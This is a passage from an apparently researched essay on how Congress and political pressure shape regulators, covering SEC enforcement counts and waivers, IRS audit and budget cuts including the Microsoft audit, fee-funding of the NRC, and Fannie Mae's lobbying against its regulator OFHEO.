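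The timing of cases also suggests that officials were managing the annual total. In fiscal 2013 the SEC was heading for a drop of about 20 per cent in its case count, but it filed 128 new cases in September, the last month of the fiscal year, and the drop shrank to about 5 per cent. The count can also understate the agency's performance. Velikonja considered 2009 an outstanding year for the SEC, especially against Ponzi schemes, which pay existing investors with new investors' money, but the agency filed fewer cases than in 2008.

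Congress did not order the SEC to pursue minor cases or to rush cases every September. The SEC chooses which figures to report, and Mary Jo White, who became its chair in 2013, argued that pursuing small violations would deter large ones. Her policy could explain some of the minor cases, but not the September rush, which goes back at least to 1999. Congress kept the agency short of money. A 2010 law authorized $2.25 billion for the SEC in 2015, but Congress appropriated $1.5 billion. Velikonja argues that the SEC's impressive totals suit the congressional committees because they hide the effects of that shortage, and she recommends setting the budget every four or five years.

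### Who pays and who gets a waiver

If the SEC prefers easy cases, small companies should suffer most, because they have fewer lawyers. Velikonja's figures are clearer evidence of a shift to easy cases than of a shift to small companies, because they don't break down the targets by size. The SEC also reports the total fines and repayments it obtains, which gives it a reason to pursue companies that can pay. The ten largest settlements produced 34.5 per cent of the money it won in fiscal 2011 and 32.3 per cent in 2012, although Velikonja doubts that reporting was the main reason for those settlements.

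Large companies do seem to have an advantage after a settlement. Some violations automatically strip a company of privileges, such as selling new shares without waiting for SEC review or raising money easily from private investors. The SEC can waive these penalties. In Roll Call's *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms*, Velikonja examined 1,620 settlements from fiscal 2008 to 2017, of which 762 should have triggered such a penalty. The SEC granted waivers in 197 of those cases, mostly to large banks and investment companies. The other 565 involved mainly individuals and smaller firms. JPMorgan Chase settled seven cases that should have triggered a penalty and received a waiver every time.

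Defenders of the waivers told Roll Call that large banks have better systems for preventing misconduct, and that shareholders and staff should not suffer for a few employees' offences. Some of the imbalance also exists because only large issuers can qualify to sell shares without review, so a small firm has no such status to lose. The SEC publishes only the waivers it grants, so outsiders can't compare the success rates of large and small applicants. The JPMorgan record is harder to defend, since blaming a few bad employees becomes less convincing with each new case.

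None of this shows that Congress obtained the waivers. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized them in 2015, and a House bill would have opened each request to public comment. The SEC's usual performance measures may have made waivers easier to grant, because a settlement adds the same amount to the case count and total fines whether or not it includes a waiver.

### Party loyalties among commissioners and staff

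Officials' party sympathies may also affect how companies fare, even if no legislator intervenes. By law, no more than three of the SEC's five commissioners may belong to the same party, but the president's party usually has the majority. In *Partisan Regulatory Actions*, Pandey, Shen and Wu (2024) compared the majority's party with the party each company's chief executive gave the most money to. They studied 1,568 investigations that the SEC opened between 2001 and 2015 and 699 public enforcement actions over accounting.

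Companies on the opposite political side from the commission's majority were more likely to be investigated. They were no more likely to face a public enforcement action, but when they did, the penalties were harsher. Investigations of these companies led to public action less often, which under the outcome test suggests that officials opened them on weaker evidence. Companies on the same side as the majority were less likely to be investigated after misstating their accounts. Pandey and colleagues controlled for contributions to members of the SEC's oversight committees, so this pattern is separate from the one Correia found.

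These effects were stronger when the majority's commissioners were younger, and commissioners with more partisan records went on to better careers. Pandey and colleagues conclude that some commissioners were trying to please their own party. Such commissioners might do what their party's members of Congress want even if Congress doesn't threaten the agency's budget.

Career staff may matter more than the commissioners. Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura (2026), in *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators*, linked the records of 4,500 SEC attorneys to voter files and political donations. Among them, Democrats outnumbered Republicans four to one between 1996 and 2023, under presidents of both parties. Which attorney supervised a case explained 18 to 28 per cent of the variation in monetary sanctions after adjustment for case type, compared with 6 to 9 per cent for the SEC chair and the regional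 office together.

When the supervising attorney and the defendant leaned towards different parties, the SEC was 3 percentage points less likely to drop the case and 7 points more likely to obtain money. Sanctions were also larger by $10.7 million, which is 42 per cent of the average. Chen and colleagues found no sign that supervisors received cases because of their politics. Share prices had fallen by similar amounts in both groups of cases when the misconduct first came to light, which suggests that investors saw them as equally serious. The cases could still differ in some hidden way, but that difference would have to affect the same attorney's cases only when the defendant supported the other party.

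Career attorneys also limit what a committee can achieve by pressing the SEC's leaders. They negotiate the terms of settlements, which resolve 89 per cent of cases. The average attorney stays for 12 years, longer than most chairs and many committee members keep their posts.

### The enforcement director's resignation

In 2026 the main allegation of political interference at the SEC came from members of Congress and concerned the White House. The agency's enforcement director resigned abruptly after six months. On 30 March Warren and fellow Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal sent separate letters to the SEC chairman, according to Orrick's *Democratic senators probe SEC chair on enforcement director's resignation, withheld data* (2026). Warren wrote that the departure followed reported disagreements inside the agency over whether to hold the president's financial backers accountable for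 possible violations.

Blumenthal cited reports that the SEC had declined to pursue "credible" fraud cases against the president's financial partners over the objections of senior enforcement staff. He wrote that about 11 days before the director left, the agency had dismissed fraud charges against a party close to the president and allowed a $10 million settlement to proceed. He asked for a list of every case in which the agency's leaders had overruled the director. Such a list would be better evidence than any of the statistical studies, because it would show what the staff recommended as well as what the agency did.

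The senators' claims remain allegations, and both senators belonged to the minority party, which could not issue a subpoena on its own. Warren also accused the SEC of filing the fewest enforcement cases in a decade, losing nearly 20 per cent of its staff and withholding its enforcement figures for fiscal 2025. If Velikonja is right about the case count, a low total could mean either that the agency stopped pursuing serious frauds or that it stopped padding its figures with cases over missing reports and follow-on cases. Congress would need the figures by type of case to know which.

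Congress still influenced the agency's capacity. In its *Letter on House FY26 FSGG appropriations* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform said a House bill for fiscal 2026 would reduce the SEC's appropriation and asked the Appropriations Committee to remove the cut. Such a cut affects enforcement against every company, whereas the favouritism Blumenthal alleged would help only the president's associates.

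## The Internal Revenue Service and large corporate taxpayers

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps information about individual taxpayers secret, just as the SEC does with the inquiries it drops. But the IRS publishes the share of returns it audits, and the laws that change its budget are public. Its audit of Microsoft also led to a public court fight and a campaign in Congress. Researchers can use these records to look for congressional influence on the agency's total effort, the mix of taxpayers it audits and its treatment of a single firm.

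### Audit rates and committee seats

Economists first studied Congress's influence on the IRS by looking at where it audits people. Hunter and Nelson (1995), in *Tax Enforcement*, applied Weingast and Moran's theory of the FTC to the IRS, modelling each state's audit rate as a result of both efficiency and politics. They found that efficiency explained part of the variation, but that the IRS also shifted enforcement away from states whose legislators sat on its oversight committees.

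Young, Reksulak and Shughart (2001), in *The Political Economy of the IRS*, found the same pattern in 33 IRS districts over the tax years 1992 to 1997. The agency audited a smaller share of individual returns in districts with a representative on a key committee and in districts that mattered to the president's election prospects. In an article for the Independent Institute, they said they had controlled for the number of revenue agents, the amount of potentially unreported income and the share of filers claiming the earned income tax credit (EITC), a benefit for low-paid workers. They concluded that the IRS was doing what Congress and the president wanted, although the Senate Finance Committee had called it a rogue agency after hearings in the late 1990s.

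A similar study gives its estimates in full. Couch, Atkinson and colleagues (1999), in *Political Influence and the Internal Revenue Service*, compared 63 districts in 1995:

audit rate = other factors − 0.13 × Senate seat − 0.14 × House seat − 0.01 × Clinton's vote share

Having a representative on the House Ways and Means Committee was associated with a lower audit rate in a district, by about a fifth of the median district's rate of 0.7 per cent. The audit rate is the percentage of individual returns that the IRS audited. The analysis also included whether one of the state's senators sat on the panel that oversaw the IRS, as well as poverty, revenue agents per head and spending on gambling, which stood in for people's willingness to take risks with their tax returns.

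This estimate is uncertain because the House seat may partly measure state size. An IRS district usually covered a whole state, and a populous state elects more representatives, so it is more likely to have one on Ways and Means. Among populous states, Ohio, Pennsylvania and New Jersey had some of the lowest audit rates, although California had some of the highest. Couch and colleagues also used a single year of data, so they could not check whether audits rose after a member left a committee, and they did not repeat the test with committees that had no power over the IRS.

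Holding the number of agents constant may repeat the redlining mistake, because committee members may affect where the IRS posts its agents.

The findings about presidents also point to different explanations. Couch and colleagues found fewer audits in states where Clinton had won more votes, which would fit a president rewarding loyal states. Young and her colleagues found fewer in states where the contest was close, which would fit a president courting swing states.

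Both studies counted individuals' returns, so they do not show whether a corporation benefits when its senator joins the Finance Committee. The motive is also unclear, because few voters would notice a gap of 0.14 percentage points, or 14 audits in every 10,000 returns.

### Budget cuts and audits of large companies

Party control of Congress and the White House is more visibly linked to the agency's total effort. Bagchi (2011), in *Do Republicans let you get away with cheating on your taxes?*, found that the IRS had 13 to 21 per cent fewer resources when Republicans held the presidency, the House and the Senate than under divided or Democratic government. Unified Republican control has been rare, so the estimate depends on few years.

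Republicans won the House in 2010, the year the IRS's budget peaked. By May 2015 they had cut it by $1.5 billion, and by early 2020 the IRS had lost more than a third of its enforcement staff, according to ProPublica's *The IRS Decided to Get Tough Against Microsoft. Microsoft Got Tougher* (2020). In 2010 the IRS audited nearly every corporation with more than $20 billion in assets, but in 2018 it audited fewer than half.

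DeHoff's *IRS releases 2021 Data Book, touts recent hike in upper-income audit rates* reports IRS figures, published in 2022, that allow a comparison with other taxpayers over the same period.

| Type of return | Fall in audit rate |
|---|---|
| Corporations with assets of $20 billion or more | 34.8% |
| Corporations with $5 billion to $20 billion | 52.2% |
| Corporations with $1 billion to $5 billion | 65.0% |
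| Partnerships | 79.3% |
| Individuals claiming the EITC | 44.8% |

Audit figures for partnerships and most large companies support critics' frequent claim that the IRS stopped auditing the powerful and kept auditing the poor. However, the audit rate for the very largest companies fell less than the rate for EITC claimants.

An audit rate has the same flaw as the SEC's case count, since it counts a brief check the same as a five-year investigation. ProPublica found that, among the largest corporations, audits ending in disagreement fell from 185 a year to 25, while those ending in agreement held fairly steady. Companies tend to agree when the extra tax is small. The IRS was therefore still auditing the largest companies, but seldom making claims they would contest.

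When money is short, the IRS cuts complex audits first, partly because audits by letter are so cheap. It conducts many audits this way, asking a taxpayer to mail in proof of a claim. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found that face-to-face audits generally made taxpayers report more honestly afterwards, while audits by letter sometimes made them report less honestly. An agency that switches to letters can therefore keep up its number of audits but lose some of the improvement in honest reporting. In 2001 the IRS was already defending its attention to EITC claimants by saying that their audits cost less.

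Large audits also need specialists, and an unfinished one brings in no revenue. Suppose an office has ten specialists and two large audits, each needing five specialists for four years. If three specialists leave, the office can finish only one audit, so losing 30 per cent of its specialists halves the number of large audits it can complete. It can still conduct audits by mail.

The revenue from a large audit is also uncertain. A company can dispute its bill at the IRS's Office of Appeals, which settles cases according to the risk of losing in court. Transfer-pricing audits examine deals between parts of the same company. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found in 2016 that appeals cut the tax due after these audits by an average of 81 per cent. Those cuts come years after the IRS has paid for the audit.

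The agency shrank again in 2025, mainly because the Trump administration cut its staff. By March it had lost 31 per cent of the revenue agents who carry out audits, according to CFO Brew's *IRS enforcement could see big cuts in 2027* (2026). The IRS's *Compliance presence* reports that it still closed 497,621 audits in fiscal 2025. *Corporate Audits Remain High Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts* (2026), by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises companies, notes that a small number of corporate audits produced nearly half of the additional tax the agency recommended, with the largest companies especially prominent. That suggests the IRS tried to protect its most valuable cases.

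However, it is easier for the IRS to recommend additional tax than to collect it. Revenue from audits fell by 35 per cent in the same year, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*.

### Nine years of money, taken back in four

In 2022 a Democratic Congress tried to free the IRS from the uncertainty of annual funding. The Inflation Reduction Act gave the agency about $79 billion on top of its yearly appropriation, to spend by September 2031, including about $45.6 billion for enforcement. Nine years of funding suits audits that take several years, but a later Congress can still cancel any money the agency has not spent or committed.

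| Law | Amount cancelled | Purpose of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-limit law, 2023 | $1.4 billion | Enforcement |
| Full-year spending law for fiscal 2024 | $20.2 billion | Enforcement |
| Full-year stopgap for fiscal 2025 | $20.2 billion | Enforcement |
| Spending law for fiscal 2026 | $11.7 billion | Operations |

These laws took back $53.4 billion, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot* (2026), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. They removed more than nine-tenths of the enforcement money. By 31 March 2026 only $85 million of it was left.

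Congress cancelled the second $20.2 billion without a separate vote on it, according to *IRS Cuts Could Cruise on Autopilot* (Christopherson, 2026), a post for a tax policy group that opposes the cuts. In 2023 President Biden's negotiators agreed to give up $21.6 billion of the IRS's money in exchange for domestic spending, and Congress put most of that cut into the spending law for 2024. A continuing resolution repeats the previous year's terms as well as its funding unless it lists an exception, so when Congress used one to fund all of fiscal 2025, it cancelled another $20.2 billion. Democratic appropriators had believed that a full-year continuing resolution would not have this effect.

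Congress nearly repeated the $11.7 billion cut in 2026. The House passed a stopgap that included it, but the Senate's version left it out. The law that took effect in September protects the remaining IRS money until 11 December, according to Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026).

The IRS also had to spend $4.8 billion of the 2022 money on staff and computer systems in fiscal 2025 because its annual appropriation was too small, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS tapped Inflation Reduction Act funds to cover 2025 filing season*. By keeping the annual appropriation low, Congress can make the IRS use extra money for new audits on ordinary expenses, without cancelling any of it.

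MeriTalk (2026) reported in November that Senate appropriators had proposed cutting the IRS's annual budget by 7 per cent for fiscal 2027, from $11.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Their bill keeps technology and operations at almost $3.2 billion, so the cut would fall mainly on enforcement and help for taxpayers.

The House committee's bill would give the IRS $10.2 billion and cut its enforcement funding from nearly $5 billion to $3.6 billion. Even the White House had requested more for enforcement, $4.1 billion, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Advances Bill Slashing IRS Enforcement Budget, SEC Funds*. Negotiations over all the spending bills had stalled by 20 November (Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026)).

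The cuts would make long audits of large companies harder to sustain. Supporters can argue, though, that the IRS should spend its money on answering taxpayers' calls, and the Senate's 2026 bill increased funding for that.

### The audit of Microsoft

The IRS's dispute with Microsoft concerns transfer pricing. A parent company that sells a valuable asset too cheaply to a subsidiary in a low-tax country moves the asset's future profits there. Tax rules therefore require the parent to charge the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on.

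In 2005 Microsoft sold the rights to its software in the Americas to a subsidiary in Puerto Rico that ran a factory with about 85 workers. The IRS calculated that the subsidiary would pay its parent about $31 billion over ten years and receive almost $70 billion in profits. Puerto Rico had promised to tax those profits at no more than 2 per cent, while the federal corporate rate was 35 per cent.

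The IRS finished a four-year audit of Microsoft's deal in 2011, but a new IRS unit for international cases thought the findings were too weak and withdrew them. Eli Hoory, an IRS attorney who took over the audit, later testified that Microsoft had assumed revenue growth of 4 per cent when it valued the deal for tax, while telling investors to expect 10 to 12 per cent. His team also found that a consulting firm had valued the new subsidiary at $30.4 billion shortly after the sale. No court has yet decided whether Microsoft's price was wrong.

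In May 2014 the IRS hired the trial law firm Quinn Emanuel to help audit Microsoft, for $2,185,500 (a figure from Fuller and Forst's *US Inbound*). The IRS had never before used an outside law firm in this way. Microsoft learned of the hiring three months later and objected that the firm also represented its competitors Google and Motorola. That November Microsoft sued to obtain the full contract, according to Fortune's *Microsoft sues IRS for details of probe on internal transactions* (2014).

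By then the legal deadline for finishing the audit was weeks away, and the IRS had issued a designated summons. This order for documents and testimony, which the agency can use only against large corporations, suspends that deadline while a court decides whether to enforce it. The IRS had not used one between 1996 and 2011.

Microsoft fought the summons in court and found support in Congress. In May 2015 Senator Orrin Hatch, who chaired the committee that oversees the IRS, wrote to the agency asking it "to immediately halt" the law firm's work and saying that hiring the firm appeared to break federal law. Microsoft, one of his largest campaign contributors, filed a copy of the letter in court a few days later. ProPublica reports that the company had turned to its friends in Congress but does not quote a request from Microsoft to Hatch, so the company's role in the letter is an inference.

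A study based on headquarters would have missed this connection, because Hatch represented Utah and Microsoft is based in Washington state.

The letter did not stop the audit. Judge Ricardo Martinez ruled that the IRS could enforce the summons, hire the firm and let its lawyers question witnesses. He found that the firm had a limited role and that IRS staff supervised it, although he was "troubled" by the unprecedented arrangement.

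### The limits of 2019

In the autumn of 2015 Microsoft joined the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups in a new coalition to change the law. Its lobbyists asked Congress to limit three tools that Hoory's team had used or considered: outside lawyers, designated summonses and the power to send a case straight to court without an appeal inside the IRS. Senator Rob Portman of Ohio introduced a bill that included all three limits, and House members from both parties introduced a similar one. Microsoft, Coca-Cola and Facebook lobbied for one or both bills.

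Congress put milder versions into the Taxpayer First Act, a broad package of IRS reforms that became law in July 2019. The act bars outside lawyers from questioning witnesses under oath. It also requires the IRS to follow a new procedure before it issues a designated summons or blocks an appeal, and to report to Congress when it does either. The limits apply to every taxpayer, but they grew out of one company's case, much as the trademark clause of 1980 grew out of the FTC's case against Formica. The package passed overwhelmingly, so the vote is weak evidence of what members thought of these clauses.

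Good arguments support the limits. Questioning a citizen under oath is a government power, and a private lawyer who exercises it may have other clients with an interest in the answers. One of Microsoft's attorneys argued that the IRS should work with a taxpayer to "find the right number", whereas trial lawyers are paid to win. Deadlines protect taxpayers from open-ended investigations, and a designated summons can suspend a deadline for years. Internal appeals give a company an independent review before a public trial.

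The coalition's claim that small businesses were in danger is less convincing. The IRS cannot use a designated summons against a small business, and it rarely used any of the three tools. Between 2010 and 2019 it blocked appeals in 13 cases besides Microsoft's, issued one other designated summons and hired no other law firm for an audit. By comparison, it completed about 18,000 audits of corporations with more than $1 billion in assets between 2010 and 2018.

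ProPublica concluded that the campaign made the IRS more timid. Its best example is from 2016, when the agency considered issuing Facebook a designated summons but let the deadline pass with its investigation unfinished. The IRS may have been responding to the attacks over Microsoft, but it was also short of staff and had used designated summonses only twice in the decade. The 2019 act itself cannot explain the fall in audits before that year.

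The IRS has not abandoned its largest cases either. It is still defending a bill of nearly $16 billion against Facebook's parent, Meta, in the US Tax Court, according to Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill*. Its dispute with Coca-Cola, worth about $20 billion, reached a federal appeals court in June 2026 (Randall 2026, *Coca-Cola's $20B tax fight reaches federal appeals court this week*). Both disputes began years ago, so they do not show that the agency is opening new cases of this size.

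In September 2023 the IRS told Microsoft that it owed another $28.9 billion in tax for 2004 to 2013, plus penalties and interest. Fortune (2023) called the case the largest audit in the agency's history. Microsoft replied in *An update on our IRS tax audit* (2023) that it had followed the IRS's own rules on cost-sharing, which entitle subsidiaries to profits from technology they help pay to develop. It added that taxes it had already paid under a 2017 law could reduce the final bill by up to $10 billion, and that it had changed its corporate structure since the audited years.

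Microsoft took the dispute to the Office of Appeals, which Hoory had considered bypassing in 2014. Nothing public shows whether the 2019 act affected that outcome. If the office cut the claim by 81 per cent, the average in the inspector general's 2016 report, about $5.5 billion would remain before penalties and interest, although a case this large may not follow the average. In its *Annual Report* (2026), published in July, Microsoft says it is still contesting the full claim and will go to court if necessary. The IRS is still auditing Microsoft's returns for 2014 to 2017.

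## Regulators paid for by their industries: nuclear power and Fannie Mae

When Congress cuts the IRS's budget, members can say they are saving taxpayers' money. They have less ground to say so about a regulator funded by its industry. Nuclear power companies pay most of the cost of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used to pay for the office that supervised them. Congress still had power over both regulators' budgets because neither could spend the money without an annual appropriation, a requirement Fannie Mae's lobbyists worked to keep.

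### How the fees work

Federal law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover most of its budget from the companies it licenses. Congress set that rule in a 1990 budget act and replaced it with a similar one in a 2019 law, which has applied since fiscal 2021. The agency charges by the hour for work on a particular plant, such as an inspection or a licence application, and spreads the rest of the cost over its licensees as an annual fee. For fiscal 2017, under the older rule, it asked for $970.2 million, of which fees would provide $851.2 million, or 88 per cent (Schneidmiller, 2017, *Congress Reduces Appropriation for NRC*).

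The NRC is exposed to Congress because of the order in which things happen each year:

1. The NRC asks the appropriations committees for a total.
2. Congress passes a law that sets the total, which may be lower.
3. The NRC works out how much of that total it must recover and sets its fees to match.
4. The companies pay, and the government counts their payments against what it has appropriated.

When Congress appropriates less for the NRC, the agency therefore charges companies less and can't raise its fees to fill the gap. In 2017 Congress cut about $65 million from the NRC's request, which left it less money to inspect companies, though it could carry over more than $20 million from the year before. If the cut fell on fees and general revenue in the same proportions as the request, companies saved about $57 million and taxpayers about $8 million.

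A levy also does not keep the agency open when Congress misses a deadline. During the funding lapse that began in October 2025, the NRC posted a notice on its *Congressional Testimony* page that it had "ceased normal operations", except for critical health and safety work and some of the president's priorities.

| | Paid from taxes | Levy that needs an appropriation | Levy outside appropriations |
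|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the yearly total | Congress | Congress | The agency |
| Who saves money if the total falls | Taxpayers | Mostly the regulated firms | The regulated firms |
| Can a spending bill hold back money? | Yes | Yes | Only by changing the agency's own funding law |
| Does a missed deadline stop work? | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | No |

Regulators in the middle column are in the weakest position, because the firms that fund them have a respectable reason to complain about how much they pay. Bills that would fund an AI regulator from fees involve the same choice.

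### The threat to the NRC in 1998

In June 1998 the Senate Appropriations Committee was about to consider a proposal to eliminate more than 700 of the NRC's 2,934 staff, including more than 500 who oversaw nuclear plants. In the NRC's *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998), Shirley Ann Jackson warned that the cuts would leave the agency unable to do its job. The committee's staff had compared the NRC with its French and Japanese counterparts. Jackson replied that France had one national utility with three standard reactor designs, while the United States had more than 40 utilities and about 80 designs. She also recognized several of the draft report's criticisms as longstanding industry complaints.

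The final cut was much smaller. The Senate passed its bill by 98 votes to 1 on 18 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for FY1999*. It gave the NRC $470.8 million, 3.6 per cent less than the president had requested.

But the agency was already cutting back its reactor inspection and oversight programmes and some of its safety research, as NRC (1998) reported in a letter of 29 July to Pete Domenici, the senator who chaired the subcommittee. It expected to lose about 170 posts by the end of fiscal 2000. Jackson asked Domenici for the Senate's figure instead of the House's slightly lower one, and for permission to pay staff to leave, but she did not ask him to restore the main cut. She wrote that the two bills had served "as a catalyst" for a revised approach to regulation in the next budget.

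This is close to what the theory of congressional dominance predicts, because a large threat and a small cut were enough to change how the agency inspected reactors. Some of the change might have come anyway, since Jackson agreed that the agency's rules needed work and wrote that several reforms were already under way.

The industry also had a serious argument. Joe Colvin, who led its trade association, told senators that the NRC's procedures were "overly prescriptive" and dated from the 1950s, when engineers knew much less about reactor safety. According to Newswise's *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus*, he also urged Congress to authorize the agency's budget one year at a time. Congress may well have been right to push for better rules, but annual authorization would also have given the companies a regular opportunity to put pressure on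 the agency.

### Political spending as a warning

The 1998 cuts applied to the whole industry. Among political scientists' studies, *Flexing Muscle* (2005) comes closest to the question of individual firms. In it, Gordon and Hafer argued that companies use political spending to show regulators that they would fight. Earlier research had mostly assumed that companies gave money to influence legislation, according to Sigelman's *Notes from the Editor* (2005).

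In their signalling model, one side knows something that the other can only infer from costly behaviour. In a simplified example with invented figures, two utilities each run a reactor. Utility A's plant is old and expensive to keep within the rules, so lighter inspection would save it $5 million a year. Utility B's plant is in good order, and lighter inspection would save it only $1 million. If inspectors find a violation at A, the company will take the dispute to its allies in Congress, while B will repair any violation found at its plant. The NRC can't tell which company is which.

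Suppose that a company has to spend $2 million a year on lobbying and contributions to look like one that would fight. A gains $3 million overall by spending the money. B would lose $1 million by copying A, so it doesn't. An official who sees the spending can therefore correctly conclude that A would fight, and can guess that its plant is the worse of the two. She may still send her inspectors to B, because an hour there leads to a repair, while an hour at A leads to a dispute with a senator. A then has even less reason to obey the rules.

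The model predicts that large donors comply less than small ones and yet face less monitoring. Nobody in Congress has to act for this to happen, as long as officials believe that someone would, and they had reason to believe it. In October 1999, a *Washington Post* report cited by Gordon and Hafer described how Microsoft, then on trial for antitrust violations, was lobbying against funding for the Justice Department office prosecuting it.

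The model also predicts that companies spend less on politics when their problems become public. If A's reactor shuts down unexpectedly and newspapers report it, the NRC will have to inspect the plant anyway and few legislators will want to defend it, so the $2 million would buy almost nothing. This prediction distinguishes the model from a simpler theory in which companies give money to get out of trouble, and so would spend more at that point. In the SEC research, companies lobbied more while they were committing accounting fraud, but this doesn't contradict the prediction because investors had not yet found out about the fraud.

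Gordon and Hafer tested the model on the NRC's inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear power plants and the political spending of their parent companies. They found strong evidence that larger donors complied less and faced less monitoring, but only "qualified support" for the prediction that companies with public problems cut their spending.

### Other reasons for lighter inspection

Large donors might simply run better plants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the NRC adds inspections when a plant's safety indicators or earlier findings raise concerns. A well-run plant would therefore get fewer inspections whether or not its owner made political donations.

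Better management could explain why large donors were inspected less, but not why they also complied less. Inspectors can't record violations where they haven't looked, so lightly inspected companies should seem more compliant than they are. This bias strengthens the finding that large donors complied less.

Another difficulty comes from the model itself. If a public failure brings in more inspectors and also leads the owner to spend less on politics, heavily inspected plants will tend to have owners who spend little on politics, even if political money has no effect on the NRC. Researchers therefore have to compare plants with similar safety records. Even then, an inspector who works at the plant every day knows things about it that are missing from any data set, a usual weakness of benchmark tests.

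The 63 plants also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because parent companies do the political spending and one parent may own several plants. According to *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent power producers over 15 years, and earlier research found that those plants generated far more electricity after the sale. A new owner may change a plant's managers and the parent company's lobbying budget at the same time.

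Inspections also vary for reasons unrelated to money. Between 2000 and 2012, inspectors recorded more than two and a half times as many low-level violations per reactor in the West as in the Southeast, according to a GAO study of how consistently the NRC identified violations, cited in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Nuclear Power Plants*. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the NRC tends to send less experienced inspectors to plants farther from its regional offices. They estimated that doubling an inspector's experience raises a plant's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. If companies in some regions also spend more on politics, a study that ignored geography could mistake regional differences in inspection for the effect of political spending.

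Officials may also go easy on a company out of concern for its finances, without thinking about Congress. In late 2001 the NRC let the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay a shutdown for a safety inspection by several weeks. During the inspection, workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The agency's inspector general concluded that the delay "was driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the owner. According to ProPublica's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, the NRC's chairman disputed this and said there had been adequate technical grounds for the delay.

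Research on utilities' donations still lacks a good natural experiment, in which the amount companies give changes for reasons unrelated to their conduct. *Power Play* tries to provide one by studying states that legalized campaign contributions from electric utilities. Gordon and Hafer themselves became more cautious about explanations based on industry influence. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in The New Rambler, describes their later chapter on mine safety as a challenge to such explanations when there is little evidence for them.

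Companies can also openly ask for less inspection. Truthdig's *Nuclear Agency Weighs Reducing Inspections to Cut Costs* reported that in 2019 nuclear companies pressed the NRC to inspect plants less often because inspections were a financial burden. More recently, the NRC has proposed large cuts in inspection hours at existing plants. CNN's Nilsen links that proposal to President Trump's executive orders, so the pressure here came from the White House. The cuts would apply to every operator, regardless of its political spending.

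### Fannie Mae and its regulator

Gordon and Hafer had to infer the threat from patterns in the data, but investigators of Fannie Mae obtained the company's emails and memos and questioned its lobbyist under oath.

Fannie Mae buys home loans from lenders and guarantees securities backed by those loans. Congress created it, but in 1968 it became a company with private shareholders, and by the 1990s it was the largest firm in American housing finance. Freddie Mac was its smaller competitor. In 1992 Congress set up the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), within the housing department, to make sure both companies stayed financially sound. The companies paid for the office through a levy, and Congress had to approve the use of the money every year.

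OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006) counts the requirement that the office's budget go through the appropriations process, along with other limits on its powers, as a key political victory for Fannie Mae's management. The company's lobbyists tried to preserve the requirement. In January 2000 one of them, William Maloni, sent Franklin Raines, the chief executive, a list of budget matters to raise, which included "keeping OFHEO in the appropriations process" and possibly using the same process to put pressure on others. OFHEO concluded that management wanted the office to be so poorly funded that it would have to rely on Fannie Mae for information and expertise.

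Besides lobbying, Fannie Mae routinely had its lawyers argue that OFHEO lacked authority for whatever it proposed. Its executives also tried to turn the Treasury and the SEC against the agency. When OFHEO gave Congress information about the executives' pay, the company suggested that members could face criminal penalties for making it public.

### The inquiry and the ten million dollars

In 2003, after Freddie Mac's accounting problems came to light, OFHEO's director, Armando Falcon, opened a special examination of Fannie Mae. The following April, the housing department's inspector general received a congressional request to investigate how OFHEO was conducting the examination, and in particular whether the office had leaked confidential information. OFHEO later found a draft on Fannie Mae's computers nearly identical to the letter Congress had sent. The report's main text dates the draft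 almost two weeks earlier, although a footnote puts it a month before that. Duane Duncan, the company's head of government relations, testified that the request had come from Fannie Mae.

The inspector general investigated OFHEO three other times at Congress's request between 2002 and 2005. One investigation was into whether OFHEO was obeying a clause in its 2004 appropriation that required it to spend at least 60 per cent of its budget on examinations and safety. Fannie Mae's lobbyists had helped write the clause. The inspector general concluded that OFHEO had met the requirement.

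Duncan said that senior executives hoped the inspector general's report on the special examination would discredit OFHEO's findings. His notes show that he knew the report's contents before publication. The law restricted its release, but it appeared on a congressional website for one hour, during which Fannie Mae obtained a copy to circulate to analysts and congressional staff. According to press reports, it showed an office divided over how aggressive to be. OFHEO maintains that the report's claim about overstated accounting problems was later discredited.

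Meanwhile the lobbyists were trying to influence OFHEO's funding. They repeatedly discussed a clause in the fiscal 2005 spending bill that would withhold $10 million from the office until it had a new director. On 22 September 2004, five days after OFHEO issued its first findings on Fannie Mae, Dow Jones reported that a Senate panel had adopted the condition. House and Senate negotiators later replaced it with a non-binding call to dismiss Falcon and his deputy.

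The clause shows why it made little difference that the mortgage companies funded the office. Withholding $10 million would have reduced the office's ability to examine Fannie Mae and lowered the company's levy, without helping taxpayers.

OFHEO was not a neutral judge of a campaign against itself. It classified the lobbying as an "unsafe and unsound" practice, a term that banking regulators normally use for conduct that endangers an institution's finances. That is a stretch, because companies have a constitutional right to petition Congress, and asking for a budget cut doesn't make a lender insolvent. But the main facts come from company documents and Duncan's sworn testimony, not from OFHEO's opinion. The evidence shows that congressional staff worked closely with the lobbyists, but much less about what the legislators themselves knew or wanted.

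### The accounts and the penalty

OFHEO found that Fannie Mae had manipulated its accounts between 1998 and mid-2004 to hit its profit targets precisely every quarter. The company overstated its income and capital by an estimated $10.6 billion.

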